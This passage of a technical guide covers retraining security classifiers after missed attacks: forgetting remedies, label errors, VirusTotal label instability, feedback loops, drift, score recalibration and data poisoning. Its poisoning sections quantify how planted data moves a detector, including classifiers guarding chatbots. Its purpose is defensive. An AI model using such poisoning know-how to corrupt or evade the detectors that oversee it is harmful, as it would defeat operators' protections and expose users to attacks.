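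This returned balanced accuracy (the average of the share of attacks and the share of harmless readings classified correctly) to target about 13.5 batches, or 1,350 readings, sooner than ordinary updating. Collecting that many readings would take more than 22 hours at one a minute, though a network with many monitored channels would collect them faster. Average accuracy rose by only about 1%. The 37% reduction in adaptation time reported in the paper's abstract comes from combining replay with a deeper neural network. Replay on its own took 13 batches longer than the deeper network to return to 95% balanced accuracy.

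More importantly, this system responds only after the detector fails. It helps the detector relearn a returning attack, but the attack's first readings have already gone through by then, and somebody has to label them before the system can measure the drop in performance. Including old attacks in every update would be a better way to prevent the failure.

The team also has to decide which examples to store. *Developing a Strong CPS Defender* (Hu, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes one method for detectors that protect industrial equipment. Hu and colleagues updated their detector on the data it had just misclassified, together with a stored set. After each round, they sorted the data by how far the detector's internal description of each example was from the average, then sampled from the sorted list. This keeps the store representative of what the current detector has learned. After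 its updates, the detector identified 89 of 103 test attacks on a simulated chemical plant and 38 of 44 on a robotic arm. They combined replay with two other techniques, so these results don't show how much the stored examples contributed.

### Limiting how far the weights can move

Operators who can't keep old data can try to limit forgetting in several ways. The simplest is a lower learning rate, which makes every training step smaller. Another is a penalty added to the loss, which grows with the squared distance between each weight and its old value. Both treat all weights alike, so they also slow learning of the new attack.

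EWC tries to be more selective by protecting each weight according to how much the old data depended on it. The method starts from a model whose weights, θ*, are at a minimum of the loss on the old data. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so moving the weights slightly raises the old loss only through its curvature. If each weight is treated separately, the old loss near that point is approximately:

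old loss ≈ constant + ½ · Σ Hᵢ · (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

Hᵢ measures how sharply the old loss curves as weight i changes. EWC estimates it by averaging the squared gradients over the old examples, which gives an importance value Fᵢ for each weight. The update then minimises:

new loss + (λ/2) · Σ Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

After computing the importance values, the team can delete the old data and keep only those values and the old weights. The number λ sets how strongly the update protects the old weights.

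In the worked example, A gives both weights an importance of about 0.014. If training on B continues until the weights stop changing, the detector catches both attacks when λ is between about 9.5 and 35. A lower λ makes it miss A, and a higher one makes it miss B. Even within that range, the scores are limited. Training on B doesn't change the first weight, which stays at 1, so the weighted sums for A and B add up to 1, and the best compromise gives each attack a score of 0.62. Replay did better because A's gradient raised the first weight. EWC holds weights in place, but it can't offset a harmful change to one weight with a helpful change to another.

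Ghobrial and colleagues say the approximation holds only if the model had reached a minimum on the old data and there was enough old data to estimate the importance of each weight. The first condition may fail after several updates, so they restart from the original model each time and train it on all the new examples gathered so far.

They tested this on a classifier of handwritten digits that had to learn noisy images over ten rounds of retraining. EWC reduced forgetting more than adjusting the learning rate alone. They also found that a very large λ could make training unstable, because each step multiplies the penalty by the learning rate. If η · λ · Fᵢ is greater than 2, the penalty moves a weight past its old value and leaves it further away than before.

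EWC has done less well in security tests. Sophos found EWC's results acceptable but disappointing, and suspected that its assumptions don't hold in large models trained on a lot of data. When Sophos estimated the curvature directly, about a third of the values were negative. A negative value turns the penalty into a reward for moving a weight further from its old value, and the resulting models were very poor. Squared gradients avoid this problem because they can't be negative.

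A lower learning rate worked better than Sophos expected. At a tenth of the usual rate, the fine-tuned model came closer to the fully retrained one on nearly every month of files. But finishing a full retraining run at the lower rate also improved accuracy, so at least part of the benefit probably came from better training in general. None of the penalties clearly improved results when Sophos combined it with replay.

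In the intrusion experiment, EWC did no better than training on new data alone once harmless traffic appeared in every stage. Ariffin and colleagues think the penalty fails when the network needs a new output for each new type of attack. A classifier with a single score for hostile or harmless doesn't need new outputs, so EWC might do better there. In the team's additional tests with other neural networks, EWC's accuracy averaged 89% when harmless traffic was always present, but its macro-F1 was about 0.32 to 0.37, so most of that accuracy came from recognising harmless traffic.

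LwF uses distillation, which means training one model to reproduce another's outputs. The team runs the old model on the new data and records its scores. It then trains the new model on the correct labels and penalises it for departing from the recorded scores. For an attack that the old model missed, the recorded score is the mistake that the update should correct. The old model gave B a score of 0.27, and the correct label is 1. If the label and the recorded score count equally, training pulls B's score towards 0.63, which slows the change and happens to leave A just above the threshold too.

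Distillation can preserve only the old knowledge reflected in the old model's recorded scores on the new data. If nothing in the update resembles an older attack, those scores contain little information about how the old model recognised it. That may be why LwF's overall accuracy in the intrusion experiment was only slightly higher than that of training on new data alone. Adding old inputs would make distillation more useful, but a team that had them could use replay.

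### Unlearning for detectors trained on normal activity

Some detectors learn only from normal activity. They estimate how probable each new event is and flag the improbable ones. They miss an attack when they estimate its probability too high. Ordinary training on that attack would make the problem worse, because it would raise the estimate further.

Du, Chen and colleagues, in *Lifelong Anomaly Detection Through Unlearning* (2019), propose reversing the training step for a missed attack. The loss on an event is L = −log P(x), where P(x) is its estimated probability. Ordinary training lowers this loss, while the unlearning step raises it:

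new weights = old weights + η · (gradient of L)

As the probability the detector assigns to the attack approaches zero, the loss grows without limit. Training can therefore keep raising the attack's loss long after the detector has begun to flag it, damaging the estimates for normal events until the detector may flag everything. Du and colleagues call this exploding loss. An ordinary classifier doesn't have this problem with a missed attack because its loss falls toward zero as the score approaches 1, and the training steps shrink along with it.

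Their first safeguard is an upper bound on L. The update minimises max(0, bound − L), which becomes zero once L reaches the bound, so the update doesn't keep raising L indefinitely. They tested several bounds on logs from Hadoop, a system that spreads data processing over many computers. The test data contained 553,366 normal sessions and 16,838 abnormal ones, and the detector flagged events with a probability below 0.00001. The table shows the results when they corrected only missed attacks.

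| Bound on the loss | False alarms | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 877 | 922 |
| 5 | 855 | 1,049 |
| 8 | 1,257 | 114 |
| 10 | 2,593 | 8 |
| 12 | 2,616 | 0 |
| 15 | 39,828 | 0 |

A bound that is too low stops the update before the detector has learned to flag the attack, and one that is too high causes too many false alarms for the operator. Du and colleagues suggest a bound of about twice the loss at which the detector raises an alarm.

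The second safeguard is to update the detector at about 1% of its original learning rate. In another test, with a less strict threshold for raising an alarm, the detector gave 1,268 false alarms before any updates. Correcting misses at the reduced rate raised this to 3,427. Correcting them at the original rate made the detector flag 552,654 of the 553,366 normal sessions.

Their third safeguard is a weighted penalty like the one in EWC. They estimate the importance of each weight from a small memory of normal data and past corrections. To check for forgetting, they ran the updated detector on its original 4,855 training sessions, all of them normal. In one setting, the original detector gave 4 false alarms on these sessions, while the updated one gave 37 with the penalty and 3,026 without it. In a test on the main data, the detector missed 32 attacks with the weighted penalty and 782 with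 a penalty that treated all weights alike. The number of false alarms was almost the same.

When Du and colleagues corrected false alarms as well as misses, both became rarer. At the stricter threshold, false alarms fell from 877 to 217 and missed attacks from 922 to 216. Each correction took about a second, while full retraining took 29 minutes.

These results assume that an expert notices every mistake and reports it immediately, which is unrealistic for missed attacks. The comparison with full retraining favours unlearning because the retrained detector could learn only from normal data and so couldn't use the missed attacks. The researchers also compared the final models on data that included the examples they had just corrected. The experiment shows that unlearning can repair known mistakes quickly, but not how well the repaired detector handles attacks unlike them.

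### When somebody tampers with the stored examples

The examples stored to keep a classifier from forgetting also give an attacker a new target, because a corrupted example affects every update that uses it. Ariffin and colleagues tested this by simulating an attacker who could change the stored examples but not access the model.

The first attack replaced the label of every stored example with a wrong one, chosen at random from the other classes. The detector's accuracy fell from 99.95% to 0.53%, about the same as with no replay. The result was nearly the same whether the store held 1%, 5% or 10% of the old data.

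The simulated attacker flipped every label in the store. The 1% refers to the store's size, so the result doesn't show that flipping 1% of labels destroys a detector. The researchers also ran the attack only in the version of the experiment where harmless traffic disappears after the first stage, so the detector never received correctly labelled harmless traffic to offset the false examples. A detector that trains on fresh harmless traffic in every update might keep more of its skill, and a few wrong labels would presumably do less damage, but the researchers tested neither case.

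Their second attack was harder to notice. They changed the timing values in some of the stored examples to a fixed pattern and labelled those examples harmless. Later updates taught the detector to associate the pattern with harmless traffic, and a real attacker could reproduce it by adjusting how fast they send packets. Overall accuracy stayed above 97%, but Ariffin and colleagues estimate that 95% to 100% of attacks with the pattern got past the detector. The estimate is rough because three of the nine underlying figures came out above 100%, which they attribute to small samples and to test data reused between rounds. The other six were all 95% or higher.

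They recommend protecting the store against unauthorised changes, looking for unusual entries, and periodically rechecking stored labels and features. These measures seem sensible, although the experiment didn't test them. They won't help if the labels were already wrong when stored, which is a separate problem with attack data.

Replay also relies on stored emails, payments and chatbot conversations, which are private and which an operator may have to delete after a set period. A small random sample is often enough, according to Sophos, but the rules may not allow the operator to keep even that.

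### Choosing a remedy

Replay is the best choice for most urgent updates if the team has old data and trusts its labels. The stored data should include harmless inputs as well as attacks, because a classifier that forgets what is harmless raises false alarms. The team should add the old examples to the training set without removing new ones to make room. These recommendations are based on tests with malware and network traffic. The same conflict between gradients can occur in a classifier that guards a chatbot, but the experiments don't show how much old data it would need.

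Full retraining is slower, but it can correct mistakes that replay may preserve, as it did with the trigger words in Li and Liu's prompt injection detector. It also avoids a problem that Hu and colleagues saw after many updates. Their detector improved at first and then got worse, because some of its neurons had stopped responding and it could no longer adapt well. They dealt with this by occasionally resetting the least active neuron. An operator could reasonably use replay for urgent fixes and retrain fully at longer intervals.

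If the operator can't keep any old data, a low learning rate or a weight penalty is better than unrestricted fine-tuning, but the evidence from security is too weak to rely on either. In that case, leaving the weights alone and adding a separate rule for the missed attack may be safer. Unlearning suits detectors trained only on normal activity, and it needs both the bound and the small learning rate to avoid causing many false alarms.

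Whichever method the team uses, it should count detections separately for each older attack. The intrusion detector with 77% overall accuracy had stopped detecting nearly all of the older attacks, and the overall figure hid this. Counting negative flips, inputs that the old version classified correctly and the new one gets wrong, would also have revealed it.

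## Can the data from a hostile episode be trusted?

Data from a hostile episode usually contain wrong labels, even if nobody has tampered with them. Reviewers overlook some attacks, mistake some harmless activity for part of the attack, and hear about other attacks only weeks later. Scattered mistakes do limited harm, but mistakes concentrated on one kind of input can teach a classifier to block that kind of input. An attacker may also plant misleading examples. The damage from these has a proven limit for one simple kind of detector, but the limit depends mainly on the attacker's share of the training data, and after an attack, the attacker may have supplied most of the new hostile examples.

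### How honest mistakes enter the labels

Suppose a team collects 1,000 chatbot sessions from the days of an attack, and 200 of them are hostile. Its reviewers recognise 90% of the hostile sessions and wrongly mark 5% of the harmless ones as hostile.

| | Labelled hostile | Labelled harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile sessions | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Harmless sessions | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

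The reviewers labeled 94% of the sessions correctly, but 40 of the 220 hostile labels (18%) are wrong. Only 20 of the harmless labels (2.6%) are wrong, but those sessions are attacks that the classifier will now learn to let through.

Hostile labels, like alarms, become less reliable as attacks get rarer, because there are more harmless sessions to mislabel for each hostile one. If only 20 of the 1,000 sessions were hostile, the same reviewers would label 18 of them hostile along with 49 harmless ones, so 73% of the hostile labels would be wrong. A team that collects data more widely around an incident will find more of the attack, but it will also mislabel more harmless sessions.

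Teams often label harmless activity as hostile because they label in bulk. An employee may keep working in an account after an attacker takes it over. If the team marks everything the account did that day as hostile, it trains the classifier to treat some of the employee's ordinary work as an attack. Security staff who test the same weakness during the incident can also leave records similar to the attacker's.

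Attacks can also be mislabeled as harmless, because most systems treat an input as harmless until somebody reports it. Knapińska and Furdek assume that the operator of an optical network can go back and mark any intrusion the detector missed. Their safeguard against forgetting depends on this because it adds stored attacks only when measured accuracy falls below 90%. Suppose 100 readings include 13 attacks, the detector and the operator both miss all 13, and the detector gets the rest right. Its real accuracy is 87%, but its measured accuracy is 100%. The safeguard doesn't start, and the update trains the detector to treat the 13 attacks as normal.

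A team can use a language model to judge the sessions, as Peng, Michael and colleagues did in *Rapid Response*. It can read far more sessions than people can, but it is likely to repeat its mistakes. If it misreads one nurse's question about overdoses as hostile, it will probably misread similar questions. A judge trained on the same data as the classifier may also miss the same attacks.

Synthetic variants then multiply any wrong label. If the team generates ten variants of each session labelled hostile, 400 of the 2,200 new examples will be based on harmless sessions. The error rate is still 18%, but the 40 mistakes have become 400 differently worded examples that look like independent evidence.

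### Scattered and concentrated mistakes

How much harm wrong labels do depends on where they fall. Take all inputs of one kind, and let t be the share of them that is really hostile. If the reviewers in the example are equally error-prone on every kind of input, the share they label hostile is:

0.9 · t + 0.05 · (1 − t) = 0.05 + 0.85 · t

With enough data, a classifier learns scores close to this share, about 0.05 for inputs that are never hostile and about 0.90 for inputs that are always hostile. These scores rank the inputs in the same order as scores learned from perfect labels would, so moving the threshold can correct the error. A threshold of 0.475 on these scores has the same effect as 0.5 on scores learned from perfect labels.

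This works only if the mistakes are spread evenly and there are enough examples for them to average out. A large neural network trained on a few hundred sessions may memorise individual wrong labels instead.

Now suppose that all 40 wrong hostile labels fall on 50 sessions in which nurses ask about drug overdoses. The classifier learns a score of about 0.8 for such questions, although none is hostile. To let them through, the team would have to raise the threshold above 0.8, and the classifier would then miss every attack that scores lower. The number of wrong labels is the same in both cases, so a team can learn little about the likely harm from an overall error rate.

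Wrong labels also distort tests. If the team tests a perfect classifier on the 1,000 sessions, it will appear to catch only 180 of 220 attacks, or 82%, and to raise 20 false alarms. A classifier that repeats all the reviewers' mistakes will appear perfect.

### What antivirus labels show about automated judges

Some of the best measurements of unreliable labels come from malware research. Many researchers label files with VirusTotal, which runs each submitted file through more than 70 antivirus engines and reports what each one found. Users have to combine the results themselves. *Maat* (2020) points out that there is no standard way to do this, and that a label based on a fixed number of engines can change when VirusTotal adds or removes engines.

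*Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 115 papers that used VirusTotal. Of the 93 that explained their method, 50 counted a file as malicious if even one engine flagged it. All but 11 of the 115 relied on a single scan.

The researchers chose 14,423 Windows program files that were new to the service and had them rescanned daily for 396 days. Over that time, the verdicts of the 65 engines they followed changed about 2.57 million times. About 68% of the changes were part of brief reversals, in which an engine switched its verdict and then switched back, usually the next day. Two-thirds of all changes coincided with an update to the engine. In another 15%, the same version of an engine gave different verdicts on consecutive scans, for reasons the researchers couldn't explain.

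The effect on a file's label depends on how many engines have to flag it before the researcher counts it as malicious.

| Engines that must flag the file | Files whose label changed at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 41.6% |
| 2 | 3.1% |
| 40 | 30.2% |
| 50 | 45.0% |

Under the one-engine rule, the most common, the label of about two files in five depended on the day of the scan. Requiring a second engine removed most of the instability, and any threshold from 2 to 31 engines kept the share of changing labels below 10%. Scanning each file on three consecutive days also helps, because it exposes the brief reversals. Excluding those reversals lowers the share of changing labels under the one-engine rule to 14.3%. Waiting longer did little good, since fewer than 10% of the files had verdicts from all 65 engines that stayed the same from day 50 to the end of the study.

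A stable label can still be wrong. Zhu and colleagues tested the engines on 356 files already known to be malicious or harmless. The malicious files were ransomware that they had disguised with code obfuscation tools. The harmless ones included 80 programs obfuscated with the same tools and 156 that weren't. Labeling a file malicious when a minimum number of engines flagged it worked well with a minimum somewhere between 2 and 15, as long as the harmless programs were not obfuscated. When the harmless programs were obfuscated, several engines, including some that researchers consider especially trustworthy, flagged many of them, and no rule worked well.

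These labeling errors are harmful because they are concentrated in obfuscated programs. Software companies obfuscate legitimate programs to protect their code, so a classifier trained on these labels could learn to treat obfuscation itself as a sign of malware. The test was small, though, and all the malware came from four ransomware programs.

The engines' verdicts are not independent either. Zhu and colleagues found groups of engines that gave very similar verdicts over time, and others whose verdicts tended to follow those of another engine. They recommend giving such engines less weight, because five matching verdicts may amount to only one independent verdict. The engines could all be reacting to the same outside blacklist rather than copying each other.

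Studies of other labels have found related problems. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Opening the Blackbox of VirusTotal*, tested the service's website scanners on phishing sites, and even the best scanners missed 30% of them. *Measuring and Explaining the Effects of Android App Transformations* (2025) draws on 971,000 reports about Android apps and altered copies of them, and warns against relying on online scanners too readily. *Android Malware Family Labeling Perspectives from the Industry* found that labels naming a malicious app's family changed over time and often differed between labelling systems. A team needs labels of this kind to count detections separately for each older attack, so its counts may change even when the classifier doesn't.

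### When the right label arrives late

Payment companies eventually get better labels than most, because customers notice missing money. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system* describes how investigators also phone cardholders about suspicious payments and record each one as genuine or fraudulent. But they can phone about only a small share of payments. Labels for the rest arrive days later, after customers have had time to report fraud.

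Suppose each day customers report 10% of the frauds they haven't yet reported. A team that retrains on the past week's payments, and treats everything unreported as genuine, will mislabel about 67% of that week's frauds. Waiting another 30 days would reduce this to about 3%, but the old classifier would keep missing the same kind of fraud in the meantime.

In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015) looked for a way to use recent labels without waiting. They trained one classifier on the investigators' labels and another on the delayed labels, then combined their scores. On two sets of real card payments, this gave a substantially higher share of correct alerts than training on all the labels together. They think the combined system did better because it reacts faster when fraud changes, and further tests in which they introduced such changes on particular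 days supported this explanation.

Another reason to keep the labels separate is that mixing them hides the weaknesses of each kind. Investigators check payments that the system has already flagged, so their labels are quick and fairly reliable but include few of the frauds it missed. The delayed labels include more of those frauds but are incomplete for recent days.

### Why teams keep finding the same attacks

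The missed attacks a team has already found influence where it looks for more. Suppose there are two kinds of attack, A and B. An hour spent looking for A turns up 0.6 attacks on average, and an hour spent looking for B turns up 0.4. The team knows of ten attacks of each kind and divides its time in proportion to the number found so far.

An hour spent on A yields more discoveries than an hour spent on B, so A's share of the discoveries grows. The team then spends more of its time on A, which increases A's share further. By the time the team has found 1,000 attacks of kind A, it has found only about 215 of kind B. It is then spending 82% of its time on A, and a classifier trained on the discoveries gets nearly five examples of A for each example of B. If the team had divided its time equally, the ratio would have been 1.5 to 1.

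In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and Neville (2017) proved, in a mathematical model, that software that tells police where to patrol can keep sending them to the same places regardless of the true crime rate. Officers record crimes where the software sends them, and the software uses those records to decide where to send them next. Crimes reported by residents weaken this feedback loop but don't remove it.

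This research concerns policing, but the same loop can form wherever past discoveries determine where people look next. Reports from customers or outside researchers should help a security team just as residents' reports help the police. They won't solve the problem if outside researchers also concentrate on attacks that are already well known.

Ensign and colleagues also show that adjusting the records before the software uses them can break the loop, so that the model learns the true crime rates. In the example, the team could recover the true figures of 0.6 and 0.4 by dividing the number of attacks found by the hours spent looking. But this works only for kinds of attack that the team spends some time looking for.

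The team could look for the others by reviewing a random sample of the inputs that the classifier let through. This takes a lot of reviewing when attacks are rare. In the running example of a million requests a day, the old classifier lets through about 999,000, of which 20 are attacks. If the team reviewed a random 10,000 of those 999,000 inputs every day, it would find one missed attack every five days on average.

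### How far planted data can move a detector

An attacker can also create wrong data deliberately, which researchers call poisoning. Some attackers want the classifier to miss a future attack, while others want it to raise so many false alarms that the operator turns it off. An attacker doesn't need access to the operator's computers if the classifier learns from inputs that anyone can send it.

The damage is easiest to calculate for a simple detector of unusual activity. The detector represents each event as a point, a list of numbers, and starts with the mean of n harmless points. It flags any new point farther than a distance r from the mean. It accepts any other point as normal and includes it in the mean. An attack that was originally farther than r from the mean will get through if earlier hostile points have moved the mean to within r of it.

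When the mean covers m points and the detector accepts another at a distance d, the mean moves by d/(m + 1). An accepted point is never farther away than r. So if k hostile points arrive with no harmless ones among them, the total movement is at most:

r · (1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + k)) ≤ r · ln(1 + k/n)

Each hostile point moves the mean less than the one before, because the mean covers more data. To move the mean by r, an attacker needs k = (e − 1) · n hostile points, or about 1.7n, where n is the number of points the detector started with. For a detector that started with 1,000 points, the attacker needs about 1,700.

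Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, prove this bound and compare it with a detector that keeps only a fixed amount of data. Detectors often discard old data to adapt when normal activity changes. If the mean always covers n points, each hostile point can move it by r/n, however many came before, so n hostile points are enough to move it by r.

| Movement of the mean | Hostile points needed if the detector keeps all its data | Hostile points needed if it keeps n points |
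|---|---|---|
| r | 1.7n | n |
| 2r | 6.4n | 2n |
| 3r | 19.1n | 3n |

Discarding old data therefore makes a large shift in the mean much easier. The researchers also tried discarding the stored point most similar to each new one, which should keep the remaining data varied. In simulations, the mean still moved steadily, and it moved faster when the points had more features.

These figures assume that all the new data are hostile. Harmless data usually arrive too, and they pull the mean back. Suppose the attacker supplies a share ν of the new points, and the mean has moved by D, measured in units of r. On average, each new point pushes the mean outward by at most ν/n, while the harmless points pull it back by (1 − ν) · D/n. The two balance when:

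D = ν / (1 − ν)

The mean can't move farther than this on average, however long the attack continues.

| Attacker's share of new data | Largest average movement of the mean |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01r |
| 5% | 0.05r |
| 10% | 0.11r |
| 20% | 0.25r |
| 50% | r |

This bound is much stronger than the first, but it assumes the detector accepts every harmless point. Once the mean has moved, the detector may start rejecting some of them, so they pull the mean back less. Kloft and Laskov show that the bound rises only slightly if the operator stops the updates whenever false alarms exceed a low limit.

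They tested the theory on 2,950 harmless web requests from a research institute and 20 kinds of attack. The attacks lay only 0.06r to 0.18r beyond the detector's boundary, so a small movement of the mean was enough to hide them. According to the formula, an attacker would need to supply about 5.5% to 15% of the new data. For one attack, the predicted share was 15.2%, and in the simulation that attack failed when the attacker supplied 14% of the data and succeeded at 16%.

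Supplying that much of a busy website's traffic would be expensive. But a team retraining after a miss deliberately selects data from the attack, so an attacker can supply a much larger share of the training data than of the traffic. In the running example, hostile requests make up 0.01% of the traffic. If one person sent all 20 missed requests, every new hostile example comes from that person. If the team then generates 50 variants of each request and mixes them with 9,000 other examples, those variants make up 10% of the training data. The bound doesn't apply to a neural network trained this way, but it suggests that the attacker's share of the training data matters more than their share of the traffic.

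Classifiers that guard chatbots also face this risk. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rapid Poison* that planted examples can enter this kind of retraining and cause both false alarms and misses.

### Attempts on deployed systems

Gmail learns partly from users who report messages as spam or as legitimate mail. Elie Bursztein, who led Google's research on online abuse, wrote in 2018 that spammers regularly tried to mislead the filter by reporting large amounts of spam as legitimate. He counted at least four large-scale attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. The spammers were attacking the labels to change how the filter classified messages they had already sent.

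The case of Microsoft's chatbot Tay is less clear. The company released it on Twitter in March 2016 and took it offline within about a day, after it posted racist and other offensive messages. Peter Lee, a Microsoft executive, wrote that a group of people had coordinated an attack on a vulnerability in Tay. He said the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one.

The Gmail attempts are better evidence than Tay that attackers try to corrupt training data. People often cite Tay as an example of poisoning, but Lee didn't say what the vulnerability was, and some of the offensive posts repeated what users had told Tay to say, which requires no change to a model's weights. Tay does show that people will quickly organise to abuse a system that responds to what they send it.

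### Defences and what they cost

A second reviewer can remove many honest mistakes. Suppose another person labels the same 1,000 sessions with the same error rates and without knowing the first reviewer's answers. Both will mark 162 attacks and 2 harmless sessions as hostile, so about 1% of the hostile labels they agree on will be wrong, instead of 18%. They will disagree on 112 sessions. If a third person settles these correctly, 4 of the original 60 wrong labels will remain. That takes 1,112 extra reviews, or about 185 hours at ten minutes each.

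The improvement depends on the reviewers making different mistakes. If the second reviewer agrees with the first on 20 of the 40 harmless sessions wrongly labeled hostile, those 20 will keep the label instead of only 2. This could easily happen if both people read the same misleading incident summary. Two automated judges trained on similar data could share mistakes for the same reason that some antivirus engines do. A team short of time could have second reviewers check only the sessions it plans to generate variants from, because wrong labels on those would spread the most.

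Provenance records let the team undo mistakes, though they don't prevent them. For each example, the team records who sent it, who labelled it and on what evidence, and which original any synthetic variant came from. If the team later learns that one of the 220 hostile labels is wrong, it can find and delete all ten variants of that session. Deleting them doesn't change a model already trained on them, so the team must also retrain from a version that predates the mistake. The records take work to maintain and may contain private information about users.

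A cap limits how much of the training data can come from one source. In the simple detector, keeping an attacker's share below 5% limits the average movement of the mean to about 0.05r. A single source is hard to recognise, though, because an attacker can use many accounts, as mass reporting to a mail filter would require. A cap may also exclude real evidence when one person carried out the entire attack, but that loss is often small if the messages all follow one template.

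The team can also quarantine new data, holding them for a time before training on them. Kloft and Laskov suggest storing the data until there are enough to estimate the false-alarm rate reliably, for example after 24 hours. The delay also gives customers and investigators time to correct labels. A day may be long enough to notice a rise in false alarms, but most late fraud reports would not have arrived yet. During the quarantine, the classifier keeps missing the attack unless the team lowers the threshold or adds a separate rule.

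A team can also test how each example affects the classifier. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues proposed this for spam filters in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008). Their method trains the filter with and without a new message, tests both versions on other messages with known labels, and discards the new message if it makes the filter clearly worse. The method identified messages designed to make the filter block legitimate mail in general, but couldn't reliably identify those designed to block one particular future email, because the test set contained nothing like that email.

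This method needs extra training runs for every example, which would be slow for a large neural network. It also needs a test set with trustworthy labels. If the same reviewers labelled the training data and the test set, an example that repeats their mistakes may appear to improve the classifier. Because of forgetting, the method can also reject a correctly labelled attack of a new kind, which may be the example the team most needs.

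For detectors that update automatically, Kloft and Laskov recommend watching the false-alarm rate. Moving the mean toward an attack also moves it away from some harmless traffic, which the detector then starts to flag. In their data, the detector normally flagged 0.1% of harmless requests, and they judged 0.5% a reasonable threshold for stopping updates and restoring a safe version. But false alarms also rise when harmless traffic changes, and stopping updates then would prevent the detector from adapting to the change.

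## When does an attack show a lasting change rather than a passing one?

A single attack rarely shows whether traffic has changed for good. The evidence is stronger if unrelated senders use the same method after the original attacker has gone. Detectors tend to get worse over the years if nobody updates them, which is a good reason to retrain them regularly. But training on a sample full of attacks makes the classifier's scores too high unless the team corrects them. Attackers also respond to each new version, so a team that retrains after every attack may never get a classifier that keeps working.

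### Three kinds of drift

Drift is a change over time in the data a classifier has to deal with. The right response depends on what has changed.

| What changes | Example | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs | Users start asking a chatbot about a new product | Add recent examples to the training data |
| The base rate | Attackers send ten times as many requests, using the same methods | Recalculate the scores or move the threshold |
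| Which inputs count as hostile | Criminals adopt a remote-support program that only technicians used before | Relabel old examples and retrain |

One attacker can cause what looks like all three kinds of change at once. In the running example of a million requests a day, suppose an attacker sends 900 extra hostile requests in one day, all containing a phrase that also appears in 200 harmless requests. The base rate rises from 0.01% to 0.1%, a new kind of request appears, and the share of requests containing the phrase that are hostile rises from zero to 82%. If the attacker leaves the next day, all three changes reverse, but a classifier trained on that day's data will still treat the phrase as a sign of an attack.

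### Telling a burst from a lasting change

The 900 requests count as one event because one person decided to send them. If a team sees one such episode in a year, and episodes occur independently at a steady rate, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about one every 40 years to about 5.6 a year. The team has learned that the attack is possible, but almost nothing about how often it will happen.

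A second, unrelated sender using the same method would be much stronger evidence of a lasting change. Suppose the team considers a burst and a lasting change equally likely. It sees a 60% chance that another sender will use the method within a month if the change is lasting, and a 10% chance if it is a burst. If one appears, the probability of a lasting change rises to 86%. If none appears, it falls to 31%. But a team tends to miss attacks that its classifier misses. If it would notice only half of such senders, finding none lowers the probability only to 42%.

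The number of accounts involved and a halt in attacks can both mislead. Ten accounts may belong to one person, so the team should check whether they share payment details, network addresses or wording. Attacks may stop only because the team blocked them, and they could resume once it removes the block. The team should therefore count all attempts, including blocked ones.

### Correcting scores after training on many attacks

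Retraining data usually contain a much larger share of attacks than live traffic does. The classifier then learns scores that suit the training data but are too high in use. Bayes' theorem gives the correction. It is simplest in odds, where a probability p has odds of p / (1 − p):

odds that an input is hostile = base-rate odds · (frequency of the input among attacks / its frequency among harmless inputs)

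If only the base rate differs between training and use, the part in brackets is the same in both. Therefore:

deployed odds = trained odds · (deployed base-rate odds / training base-rate odds)

Suppose half the training data are hostile, or odds of 1 to 1, while 0.01% of live requests are hostile, or odds of 1 to 9,999. A score of 0.99 corresponds to odds of 99 to 1 under the training mix, so the odds that a live request with that score is hostile are 99 to 9,999, a probability of about 1%.

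| Score after training on half hostile data | Probability that a live request is hostile |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 0.09% |
| 0.99 | 1% |
| 0.999 | 9% |
| 0.9999 | 50% |

A request that scores 0.5 is no more likely to be hostile than one picked at random.

The correction lowers every score without changing their order, so moving the threshold has the same effect. The best threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If a missed attack is 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, it is worth flagging any request with at least a 0.1% chance of being hostile, which corresponds to a score of about 0.91 on the table's scale.

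The same formula applies to a temporary rise in attacks. If the base rate increases tenfold, a score of 0.99 means a 9% probability of an attack instead of 1%. The team can lower the threshold and raise it again afterwards, which is much easier than undoing a change to the weights.

The formula fails if the attacks in the training data differ from those in live traffic, as they do when most of the training attacks come from one attacker. Scores may then be too high for requests that resemble that attacker's and too low for other attacks, and no single factor can correct both. Large neural networks may also give scores that don't match real probabilities, even on their own training mix.

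A team can avoid some of these problems by setting the threshold on recent traffic. To flag about 1,000 requests a day, it runs the new version on a day's million requests and sets the threshold at the 1,000th-highest score. At most 100 of the flagged requests are hostile, so at least 900 are false alarms. This method requires no labels, but it doesn't show how many attacks the classifier catches, and the team has to repeat it after every retraining.

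Changing the share of attacks in training shifts the scores and also changes the shape of the boundary between hostile and harmless inputs, as Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) point out in *TESSERACT*. They trained Drebin, a detector of malicious Android apps, on different mixes of apps from 2014, then tested it on about 201,000 apps from 2015 to 2018, of which about 10% were malware.

| Malware in the training data | False alarms | Missed malware |
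|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,616 | 15,637 |
| About 10% | 3,201 | 13,251 |
| 55% | 12,053 | 10,409 |
| 95% | 48,891 | 5,878 |

Raising the share of malware in the training data from 10% to 55% added about three false alarms for each extra malicious app caught, which many operators would accept. With the same error rates, it would add about 3,500 if only 0.01% of apps were malicious.

### How quickly detectors age

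Many published tests hide ageing because they mix old and new files at random, so a detector trains on files from the same period it is tested on. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) argued in the original *TESSERACT* that this had inflated the reported accuracy of malware detectors. Kan and colleagues extended the work to 259,230 Android apps from five years. With random mixing, the detector Drebin had an F1 score of 0.85 (F1 is high only if a detector finds most malware and raises few false alarms). When they trained it on apps from 2014 and tested it on later ones, its average F1 score was 0.72 in the first year, 0.51 in the second and 0.39 in both the third and fourth.

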